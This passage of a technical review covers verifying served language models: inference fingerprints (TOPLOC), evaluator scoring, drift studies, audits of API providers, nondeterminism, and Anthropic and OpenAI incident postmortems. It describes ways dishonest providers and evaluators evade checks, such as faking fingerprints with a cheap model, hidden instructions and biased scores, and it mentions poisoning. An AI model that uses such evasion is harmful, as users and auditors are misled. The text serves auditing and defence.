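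The values never match perfectly because different GPUs round differently. The checker therefore allows up to 38 of the 128 values to differ in their exponent, the part of a number that sets its rough size, and also limits the differences in the remaining digits. In tests with different GPUs and software, at most 28 exponents differed when the provider was honest. At least 125 differed when the provider used another model, and at least 67 differed when it secretly added an instruction, such as to always praise tacos.

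Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives. But they chose the limits after looking at these same measurements, so the result is weaker evidence of how the check would perform under new conditions. They also list cheats that TOPLOC may miss. Slight retraining or a tiny change to the instructions barely changes the values, and 8-bit precision is hard to tell from 16-bit. A provider can also write the answer with a cheap model and then run the expensive one over the finished text to produce a valid fingerprint, because the check shows only that the right model processed the text, not that it wrote it.

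This kind of check also matters for training. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) presents a reasoning model trained through reinforcement learning on machines around the world. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and learns from the ones that earn a high reward, so much of the work that strangers could fake is ordinary text generation.

### When the judges lie

If there is no agreed model to rerun, a network can judge the answers instead. In Proof of Quality, several evaluators score each answer from 0 to 10, and the combined score determines the provider's pay. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) simulates dishonest evaluators who use one of four strategies. They add random noise to scores, raise them, lower them, or occasionally change them by a large amount.

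Combining evaluators' scores poses the same problem as combining updates, except that each score is a single number. Suppose three honest evaluators give a poor answer 3, 3 and 4, and two friends of the provider each give it 10. The mean is 6, the median is 4, and a trimmed mean that drops one score at each end is 5.7. Tian and colleagues, of the company DGrid AI, report that robust rules tracked the true quality of answers more closely than the mean did. They also found that some honest evaluators were so poorly suited to a task that they tended to give better answers lower scores. Their experiment replayed recorded scores in a simulation, with no live network or real money.

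A robust rule still fails when most of the evaluators drawn for an answer are dishonest. If 30% of all evaluators are dishonest, this happens for about 16% of answers with five evaluators each and about 5% with fifteen. Using more evaluators costs more, and in the simulation each evaluator earned less.

The network can also adjust how much it trusts each evaluator. If d is the distance between an evaluator's score and the combined one, divided by 10, the rule of Tian and colleagues multiplies the evaluator's weight by

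$$1 + \lambda\,(0.5 - d),$$

where λ sets the speed of adjustment, and keeps the weight below a fixed maximum. An evaluator loses trust only if it is more than five points off. One that is always four points off gains trust, though more slowly than an accurate one, and if both continue long enough they reach the same maximum. The rule can therefore remove crude liars but may not remove moderate ones.

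Evaluators also earn more the closer their scores are to the combined score. This discourages lying as long as most evaluators are honest, but it also penalizes an expert who notices an error the others missed.

### Checking the work or limiting its influence

Unlike robust aggregation, verification doesn't need an honest majority. If nine of ten workers cheat, a reliable checker can still find all nine by recomputing their work, whereas any robust aggregation rule would let them determine the result. This matters most in open runs, where nobody knows how many people control the workers.

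A checker can verify a machine's result by recomputing it, but honest machines with different hardware get slightly different results. The checker must therefore allow a tolerance, and an attacker can stay within it. If the checker accepts gradients that are off by 1% of their length, an attacker can shift its gradient by that much in the same direction every round. Recomputation can remove large errors and averaging can dilute small ones, so using both works better than using either alone.

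The checker also needs the training data. This is easy to arrange in open runs that train on public web text, because the operator assigns the data and can keep a copy. Honest updates in these runs are also similar to one another, as they are in a data centre. An honest majority is the hardest condition to meet in an open run.

In a group of hospitals, by contrast, an honest majority is plausible, but outsiders can't repeat calculations on private data. If the hospitals also hide their updates with a protocol like Giskard, nobody can score an individual update by its effect on the loss. The hospitals must then rely on robust aggregation and accept the error floor caused by differences in their data.

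Even full access to a hospital's computer would not reveal label poisoning, because the computer calculates the correct gradients for the false labels. A doctor would have to look at the scans to find the false labels.

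## Measurements of served models over time and across machines

Researchers measure how data drift and concept drift affect a model by testing a fixed version of it on increasingly recent data. To detect changes in a model sold under one name, they ask it the same questions at different times or through different providers and compare the answers.

### How fixed models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard types of model: a linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. Their 32 datasets covered the weather in Basel, delays at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each time, they trained the model on one year of data up to a random date $t_0$ and tested it on data from dT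 days later. They measured ageing by the ratio

$$E_{rel}(dT) = \frac{\text{MSE}(t_0 + dT)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. A ratio of 2 means that this error has doubled since training. If a model at first explains 80% of the variance in the data, doubling its error cuts that share to 60%.

Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the combinations, but they don't state how large a rise in the ratio counted as degradation. Some models declined slowly, while others failed suddenly after a year of good results. On one dataset, the neural network failed suddenly like this, while the linear regression stayed accurate. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide for pathology departments, warns against reading the 91% as the share of pathology AI tools that will degrade.

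A fixed model's expected error depends only on the joint distribution P(x, y), so it can't change unless that distribution does. Vela and colleagues found degradation even after excluding datasets with abrupt changes, but they go too far in concluding that drift in the data can't fully explain ageing. Their results do show that a change too gradual to cause alarm can ruin one model and leave another unharmed. A random forest, for example, averages values from its training data, so it can't predict a stock price higher than any in that data, and a steady rise in the price is enough to make it fail.

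The ratio also can't distinguish an ageing model from a harder task. If a stock becomes more volatile, even a model trained yesterday makes larger errors. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a study of suicide-risk models, therefore compares each old model with a "newborn" one trained in the same year as the test data. It compares their AUC, the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Under two of the five training methods, eight-year-old models had an AUC more than 17% below that of newborn ones. The method that aged least lost only 5%, but mainly because it was worse to begin with.

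Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, found a similar trade-off in models that classify American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013 by sex. The best convolutional networks, which are designed for images, scored 92.8% on portraits from the end of the training period and about 79% on later ones. A small network without that design lost only 7 points, from 69.3% to 62.3%. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust. However, the convolutional networks were still about 17 points better on the later portraits. They also started further above the 50% expected from guessing, and lost about 32% of that advantage, while the small network lost about 36% of its own.

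Stability in these tests also depended on the task. The pretrained language model DeBERTa-v3 was the most stable model at predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, but it had the second-largest decline at sorting scientific abstracts by subject.

Models age at very different rates. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), the AUC of a classifier of forum questions fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 within 52 weeks, worse than random ranking. Retraining every 13 weeks brought it back to around 0.80 each time. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors of the web addresses that malicious software generates. Detectors trained on 2023 data deteriorated rapidly within one or two years, so yearly retraining helped only briefly. In contrast, *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models from ten training years on Hong Kong patients from 2018,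 and the model trained on 2008 data still had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the model trained on 2017 data.

### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

AUC can hide ageing because it depends only on the order of a model's predictions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts, when a patient arrives at an emergency department, whether they will need a bed. The model was trained on 133,814 emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested on 455,496 visits from the next six years. Its AUC was 0.860 in the training period and averaged 0.875 afterwards, but its forecast of the number of beds needed went from almost no error on average in the training period to being off by an average of 7.4 beds a day.

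Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance of admission for each of 50 patients and a 20% chance for each of another 50, but the true chances have doubled to 20% and 40%. The model still correctly ranks the second group as more likely to be admitted, but the hospital expects 15 admissions and gets about 30.

Retraining twice a year on all earlier data cut the average error to 4.0 beds. Retraining four times a year did no better, with an error of 4.5. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.) Even with retraining, the error grew over the six years. Williams and colleagues point out that a recent change has little weight in a training set that also contains all the older data.

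*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems that one healthcare organisation used on real patients for 18 to 24 months without modifying them. One predicts which patients will soon need intensive care. Its AUC was 0.82 before deployment, 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that. Its calibration slope, which should be 1 and falls below 1 when predicted risks are too extreme, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71 over the same periods. An operator who monitored only AUC would have noticed the problem months later than one who also monitored calibration.

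The decline in calibration correlated more strongly with missing and late inputs than with changes in patient demographics. This is useful for monitoring because software can count missing inputs immediately, whereas a confirmed diagnosis took up to eight weeks to arrive for one of the systems. However, the correlations come from a single organisation and don't prove that incomplete records caused the decline.

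### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

These studies used models known to be unchanged, but people who rent a model usually can't check whether theirs has changed. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks daily and monthly, to track how the service changed but not why.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at it.

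Critics objected that a change in the form of an answer can look like a loss of ability on such tests. For example, if a test runs each answer as a program, a new version that adds formatting marks around the same correct code will fail every time. The prime-number result is open to a similar objection, since Chen, Zaharia and Zou attribute part of the drop to GPT-4 less often following instructions to reason step by step. If half the numbers are prime, a model that skips the reasoning and always gives the same answer scores 50%, even if it could solve the problems with a different prompt.

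The distinction hardly matters to a company whose software expects the old format, because the software breaks either way. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) also points out that the study compared two openly different versions. The study therefore measured the effect of an update and didn't test whether a provider had changed a model it presented as fixed.

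### Testing whether two services run the same model

An auditor can test whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model without scoring the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this with the squared maximum mean discrepancy, introduced earlier for comparing old and new inputs. Here, the similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token.

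Suppose the original model answers a prompt with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and a provider's service answers it with "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". Two answers match in two words if they come from the same source and in 0.5 words on average if they come from different sources, so the squared discrepancy is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. To check whether such a value could be due to chance, the auditor can use the same random reshuffling as in tests of inputs.

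The main simulations used 250 answers from each source, an average of ten for each of 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues altered models in known ways, such as storing the weights with fewer bits or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-written. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median detection rate was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test always detected a switch to a different model, except between members of the Llama family, where the rate was about 75% in the two examples given.

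In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 services through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. A service failed only if its answers differed from those of Meta's published weights run at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Eleven failed, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon Bedrock. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 0.3 failures would be expected by chance. Each test cost less than \$1. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, an audited company whose services all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and have published their software and data, so others can repeat the audit.

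A failed test doesn't mean that the answers are worse. On programming tasks, the size of the discrepancy accounted for only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. A pass doesn't prove that the provider is running the right model, either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, stresses that a pass covers only the samples tested. The test flagged GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 at one of these services.

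### Tracking token probabilities

Small changes in a model are hard to detect from its text because each token is one random draw. Suppose the probability that an answer begins with "Hello" falls from 0.60 to 0.58. An auditor who knows the old probability exactly and counts first words needs about 5,400 answers before the difference reaches three standard errors. Some services also return the probabilities, which can reveal the change after a few requests.

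Chauvin and colleagues send a service the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They average each token's log probability over several requests and compare the averages from two periods. To test the method, they made 290 altered versions of five open models, some changed by only one training step. The table compares the method with two alternatives. AUC here is the chance that a test gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one.

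| Test | AUC | Tokens per test | Cost of a year of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 220,000 | \$332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 49,000 | \$146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | 48 | \$0.14 |

The confidence intervals for the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944) and token probabilities (0.864 to 0.958) overlap, so it is uncertain which detects changes better. The two methods' costs differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

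Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each 24-hour window with the one before and reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per service per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, but most of the services they tracked appear to have offered such models.

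Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 changes were real. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The study therefore has no false-alarm rate for services in use. It probably missed small changes because its threshold was high. It might also miss a change if a provider moved its users to a new version over several weeks, because adjacent days would differ very little.

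The method works only where providers return probabilities, and 23% of the 710 services reached through the OpenRouter gateway did. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each request more expensive. A dishonest provider could also recognise the letter "x" and send it to the old model.

### Why identical weights give different answers

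Chauvin and colleagues need a statistical test because the probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model. Part of the reason is that the order of addition affects rounding. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an example:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1 .$$

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to change the last stored digit of 10²⁰, so it disappears.

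In 2025, researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab argued that a model's answers vary mainly because the load on the server changes. A common explanation had been that a GPU's parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order, but the researchers found that running a language model usually involves no additions whose order depends on which calculation finishes first (quoted in Willison, 2025, *11th September 2025*).

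A server processes requests that arrive at about the same time as a batch, and its software divides the work in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. In a small batch, it may split a long sum into parts and add the subtotals, while in a large batch it may add the same numbers in one go. The totals then differ slightly. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, this difference can change which one scores highest, and all later tokens then follow from a different text. A user who has turned off random sampling can therefore still get different answers to the same prompt depending on how busy the server is.

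Batch-invariant software adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers with ordinary software and only one with batch-invariant software, with a computing overhead of about 34%. The overhead is likely to vary with the model and software. Morph has an interest in the subject because it sells a code-editing service and advertises its consistency.

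The fix removes the effect of load, but different GPU types or software versions may still round differently. A provider whose replicas all have the same hardware and software could send one request to all of them and compare the results bit by bit. Any difference would then point to a fault or a wrong setting, and the provider would not need the hundreds of labelled cases that an accuracy test requires.

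### When generating and training machines disagree

Small numerical differences can also disrupt reinforcement learning. One program generates answers quickly, and another uses them to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they assign different probabilities to the same token because they differ in calculation routines, order of addition and numerical precision. The training program therefore computes gradients from answers that, in effect, come from a slightly different model.

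These differences can compound over a long answer. Let q be the probability that the generating program assigned to a token, and p the probability that the training program assigns to it with the same weights. If p/q is 0.999 for each of 1,000 tokens, the ratio for the whole answer is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. In practice, ratios above and below 1 partly cancel.

The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny difference in the scores used to select experts can send a token to a different one, and the two programs then perform different calculations.

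*FP8-RL* (2026) reviews several remedies for the mismatch between the generating and training programs. Importance sampling multiplies an answer's contribution to the gradient by its probability under the training program divided by its probability under the generating program. If the generating program produces an answer 20% of the time and the training program would produce it 10% of the time, the answer counts half. Developers often cap very large ratios or ignore the answers that have them, which reduces noise but leaves some of the mismatch uncorrected. For mixture-of-experts models, the training program can reuse the experts chosen during generation.

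Developers can also make the two programs agree to the last bit. In the Thinking Machines experiments, training became unstable without any correction. Importance sampling helped, and training was stable when the two programs agreed exactly.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes changing only the number format, from bfloat16 to FP16. FP16 has three more bits of precision, so its rounding errors are about one-eighth as large. The paper reports that the switch almost eliminated the mismatch and made training faster and more stable. However, FP16 has a narrower range, so large values overflow more easily. The paper describes corrections such as importance sampling as often complex and inefficient.

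*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives a more favourable view of such corrections. It describes VeXact, a system in which both programs agree exactly. Comparisons with VeXact showed that mismatch alone can destabilise training in many setups. Neither recalculating the probabilities with the training program nor using the generating program's probabilities directly fully solved the problem, but carefully configured combinations of existing corrections came close to VeXact's results. An engineer can therefore get stable training without exact agreement, but may need an exact system to find out whether instability comes from rounding or from something else, such as a poor step size.

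### From a detected change to its cause

An outside auditor can use a statistical test with a known false-alarm rate to show that the distribution of a service's answers to certain prompts has changed, or that it differs from that of a reference model. The shop whose letter changed category overnight could use such a test to rule out chance if it had kept enough earlier answers.

The auditor can't identify the cause because new weights, weights stored with fewer bits, a hidden instruction, a different GPU and a new way of splitting sums can all change token probabilities. If two of them change the probabilities in the same way, the auditor can't distinguish them by any test of the outputs. Chauvin and colleagues don't try to separate changes to the model from changes to the machines, since either can affect users.

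When a model's weights are published, an auditor can narrow down the possibilities by running the model with several settings and seeing which one matches the service. If the answers match a 4-bit copy and not the original, the provider probably uses compressed weights, although some other alteration could produce similar answers. With a closed model, the auditor can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones. The pattern of a change sometimes hints at its cause. On one service from the provider Chutes, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues suspect a superficial change in the tokenizer, the part that converts between text and the numbers the model uses.

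A fault in a single replica is hard to detect from outside. If one of 100 replicas is faulty and the service assigns requests at random, only two or three of an auditor's 250 answers would come from the faulty replica. The squared discrepancy would be 10,000 times smaller than if all replicas had the fault. If the service always sends the auditor's requests to the same few replicas, the auditor may never receive a faulty answer. The provider can investigate such a fault much more easily if it records which replica handled each request and what software that replica was running.

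## Incident reports and interviews with operators

When users complain that a service has got worse, the provider sometimes publishes a postmortem explaining what went wrong and what it has changed. The provider can disclose causes that an outside audit can't identify, but it also decides what to include, and outsiders can check very little of the account.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why some of the company's Claude models gave worse answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs these language models on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Customers reach them through Anthropic's own service or the cloud services of Amazon and Google.

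One fault was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. Short requests got worse answers on those servers. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

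About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a series of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began.

A second fault put stray characters into answers. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured the TPU servers of its own service. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. This affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 for eight, until Anthropic withdrew the change on 2 September. The postmortem doesn't give the share of requests affected. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters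 to its release process.

The third fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token. The program calculated probabilities in the 16-bit format bfloat16, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, set some steps to run in 32 bits. For example, bfloat16 rounds a probability of 0.4012 to 0.4004. If one step finds a maximum of 0.4012, and the next reads the rounded values and keeps only tokens that reach that maximum, the most probable token is dropped.

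The engineers worked around the problem, and on 26 August 2025 (25 August in another passage of the postmortem) they replaced the workaround with what they believed was a proper fix. This exposed a different bug that the workaround had been hiding. The servers used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and at certain batch sizes the compiled version returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

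Anthropic confirmed this compiler bug only for the model Haiku 3.5, and again didn't say what share of requests was affected. It withdrew the change from that model on 4 September. On 12 September it also withdrew the change from Opus 3, after user reports that fitted the bug. It later did so for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem there. The servers now use an exact method, which is slightly slower.

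### Why it took so long

The postmortem doesn't include the dates when engineers discovered each fault. Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like normal variation, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. The company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The faults also overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's change in routing.

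Anthropic's early public accounts were incomplete too. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice that listed two bugs. A 12 September update to the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the affected models. The postmortem five days later described three bugs.

A general accuracy test had little chance of finding the routing error in its first weeks. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally answers 90% of test questions correctly and every misrouted answer is wrong. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, accuracy falls to 89.3%, and the test needs about 15,600 questions for that drop to equal three standard errors. If misrouted answers are only somewhat worse than normal ones, the test needs more questions.

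All three faults were served-model changes, caused by new software or settings. The stray characters and the compiler bug were also Byzantine faults, because servers returned well-formed answers with wrong content. In the routing error, the servers worked as configured, and the mistake was in the router, the software that chose the server. The routing error counts as Byzantine only if the router is one of the machines under consideration.

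Replication with voting would have been of limited use, because a bad release can reach every TPU server at once and leave no correct majority. A vote among a TPU, a GPU and a Trainium chip would have been more likely to work, but it would have taken three times as much computation.

### Later reports from OpenAI and Anthropic

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints about its programming agent, Codex, in autumn 2025. Neither the team's own use of Codex nor its main product statistics had shown a problem. The team found several small causes but no single large one.

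OpenAI's team ran the same evaluations on every type of hardware. It also trained models to predict, from details such as the server cluster and operating system, whether users would keep using Codex. The evaluations showed slightly worse performance on some older machines, the retention analysis gave this some support, and OpenAI took those machines out of service. Tibo doesn't say how many requests they had handled. Removing them was itself a served-model change. It is unclear whether the machines had a Byzantine fault, because the report doesn't say if they miscalculated or merely rounded differently.

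Another cause was a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output follows a required format. The bug produced token sequences that were unusual for the model, and the model sometimes switched languages in mid-sentence, in one example from English to Korean. The bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. It was a Byzantine fault in the broad sense. Tibo gives no starting date, so the bug may have been there from the beginning, in which case it did not change the service.

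Part of the decline came from data drift, a change in how people used Codex, rather than from a change to the served model. When a conversation gets too long, the program replaces it with a summary, and evaluations showed that results got worse with each summary in a session. A growing share of sessions needed summaries, and users were also connecting more external tools.

A dedicated team can miss a fault even after a week of full-time work. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, traces a different Codex problem to a security change that OpenAI released on 1 October 2025, a month before the company published its findings. johnzfitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026. The account is the developer's own, but it links to the public bug report and the fix.

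Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, covers three changes to the software around the models. The servers that run the models were working normally.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results at medium, which it considered acceptable. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days.
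- On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the model lost track of why it had made earlier choices. The bug passed code reviews and several kinds of test, because it arose only in sessions that had been idle and an unrelated change hid it in most of them. The fix took 15 days.
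- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. A broader set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

To Claude Code users, all three were served-model changes. Only the deleted reasoning was also a Byzantine fault, because in the other two cases the software worked as intended. An auditor tracking token probabilities on Anthropic's API, the interface for other companies' programs, would have found none of them.

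By then, according to Fortune (2026), several users had said they were cancelling their subscriptions, and an executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Loud complaints give a provider a reason to investigate and publish. A fault that users don't notice, or that a provider fixes quietly, leaves no postmortem, so these reports can't show how common such faults are or what a typical one looks like.

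### Which checks would have caught which fault

The reports describe similar checks. The table gives estimates of how well three of these checks would have worked on six of the faults, based on the published causes.

| Fault | Fixed test prompts for each group of servers | Comparison between chip types | Release in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | only with short prompts on the long-context servers | no | unlikely |
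| Stray characters | yes, with a character check | yes | yes, with a character check |
| Compiler bug | only at the affected batch sizes | only at the affected batch sizes | possibly |
| Older Codex hardware | yes | yes | no, already in use |
| Deleted reasoning | only after an hour's pause | no | possibly |
| Word limit | yes, with broad enough tests | no | possibly |

The servers with the long context window may have done well on the long requests they were meant for, so a test there would have needed short prompts to detect the routing error. A more direct check would count how many short requests reach those servers. Anthropic's earlier tests missed such errors, and it now plans to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

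Checking for stray characters doesn't require an answer key and takes far less data than an accuracy test. If one answer in 1,000 contains a Thai word that doesn't belong there, 3,000 test answers have a 95% chance of including at least one such answer. The same check could have found the language switching in Codex.

Test prompts also have to run under realistic load. The news site openclaweco reports that developers of the GLM-5 models could not reproduce garbled answers until they simulated the live service's traffic, and even then only three to five requests in 10,000 went wrong. At that rate, 250 test prompts have about a 10% chance of producing at least one bad answer. The developers found a useful signal in speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several tokens with little computation and the main model accepts or rejects them. Unusually few accepted tokens pointed to garbled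 text, and unusually many pointed to repetition.

Releasing a change in stages limits how many people it can harm, but someone still has to notice the harm. Anthropic was already trying changes on small groups first in 2025, yet its routing error affected about 0.8% of requests, much like a small first stage, for 24 days without anyone identifying it. After the 2026 faults, the company promised longer trial periods and more gradual releases for changes that might make answers worse. It also wants more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code.

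All three investigations began with user reports. These reports are more useful if the provider can link them to a machine. OpenAI changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that handled it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

Rolling back to an earlier version can work before anyone understands the cause, as Anthropic's precautionary rollback of Sonnet 4 illustrates. But the operator has to know which change to undo. To make this easier, OpenAI removed more than 60 of the switches that turn features on and off, which left fewer possible causes to check.

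### What engineers said about drift

Interviews from before ChatGPT's release show that engineers were already using many of these checks. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers who ran models for purposes such as self-driving cars, banking and customer support. They recruited the engineers through professional contacts and online groups, and spoke with each for 45 to 75 minutes.

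Many of the engineers released new models in stages. Some first ran a model in shadow mode, where it makes predictions on live data but users don't see them. Shadow mode can't fully test a system that recommends products, because users can't click on recommendations they don't see. Several engineers also kept an older or simpler model ready in case the current one failed.

The engineers worried surprisingly little about slow drift because they retrained their models often, at intervals ranging from an hour to a few months. None described a scientific way to choose the interval. One team's training took three to four hours, so it started the next run as soon as the last one ended.

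Retraining is a weaker remedy than these answers suggest. It needs recent labels, and one engineer got them at least two weeks late and sometimes not at all. The hospital admission model described earlier also became less accurate over six years despite regular retraining. The interviewees were more troubled by sudden changes caused by missing or corrupted data, and a retrained model may learn from that data.

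False alarms were the most common complaint about monitoring. Engineers often set an alert on every input and output of a model, so some alert was nearly always going off, as expected from the earlier calculation for 100 replicas. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. No participant had found a setting that caught real failures without many false alarms.

### What organisations said about poisoning

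For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations about deliberate attacks. Of these, 22 were in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care. At each organisation, they spoke to a machine learning developer and the person responsible for security. Ten organisations chose poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most, more than chose any other. (The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one.) Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about their defences, 22 lacked the right tools.

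These answers show how worried respondents were about attacks, not how often attacks happen. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that some of the concern about poisoning comes from the fame of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to write offensive messages. They left drift out of the study and included no start-ups.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports on an anonymous questionnaire about practitioners' security concerns and experiences. Of 139 practitioners, 17.3% said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. Many of the descriptions were vague or concerned ordinary security problems such as data breaches. Only five described attacks on machine learning itself, and two of those were poisoning. In one, a case of label poisoning, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged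 the work.

Two cases among 139 people is 1.4%, but even with a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 5%. The uncertainty is greater here because the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and online communities, and several people declined because they knew too little about the subject or thought it irrelevant to their work. The answers also wouldn't include undetected poisoning.

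Many of the operators who dismissed poisoning said that outsiders had no access to their training data. That is a good reason in a closed data centre, but not in an open training run or a federated system with clients the operator doesn't control.

A badly configured filter left one malware family overrepresented in a participant's training data, which made the model worse and looked like a poisoning attack. Grosse and colleagues often couldn't tell from a description whether an incident was an attack or an unintentional failure, and in some cases the participants weren't sure either.

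A more recent survey is too small to show whether practice has changed. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, questioned 12 professionals, some recruited at a conference in 2023. They report that respondents with a security background worried more about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no significant difference. But they ran six significance tests, and neither of the two results for security remains significant after a Bonferroni correction.
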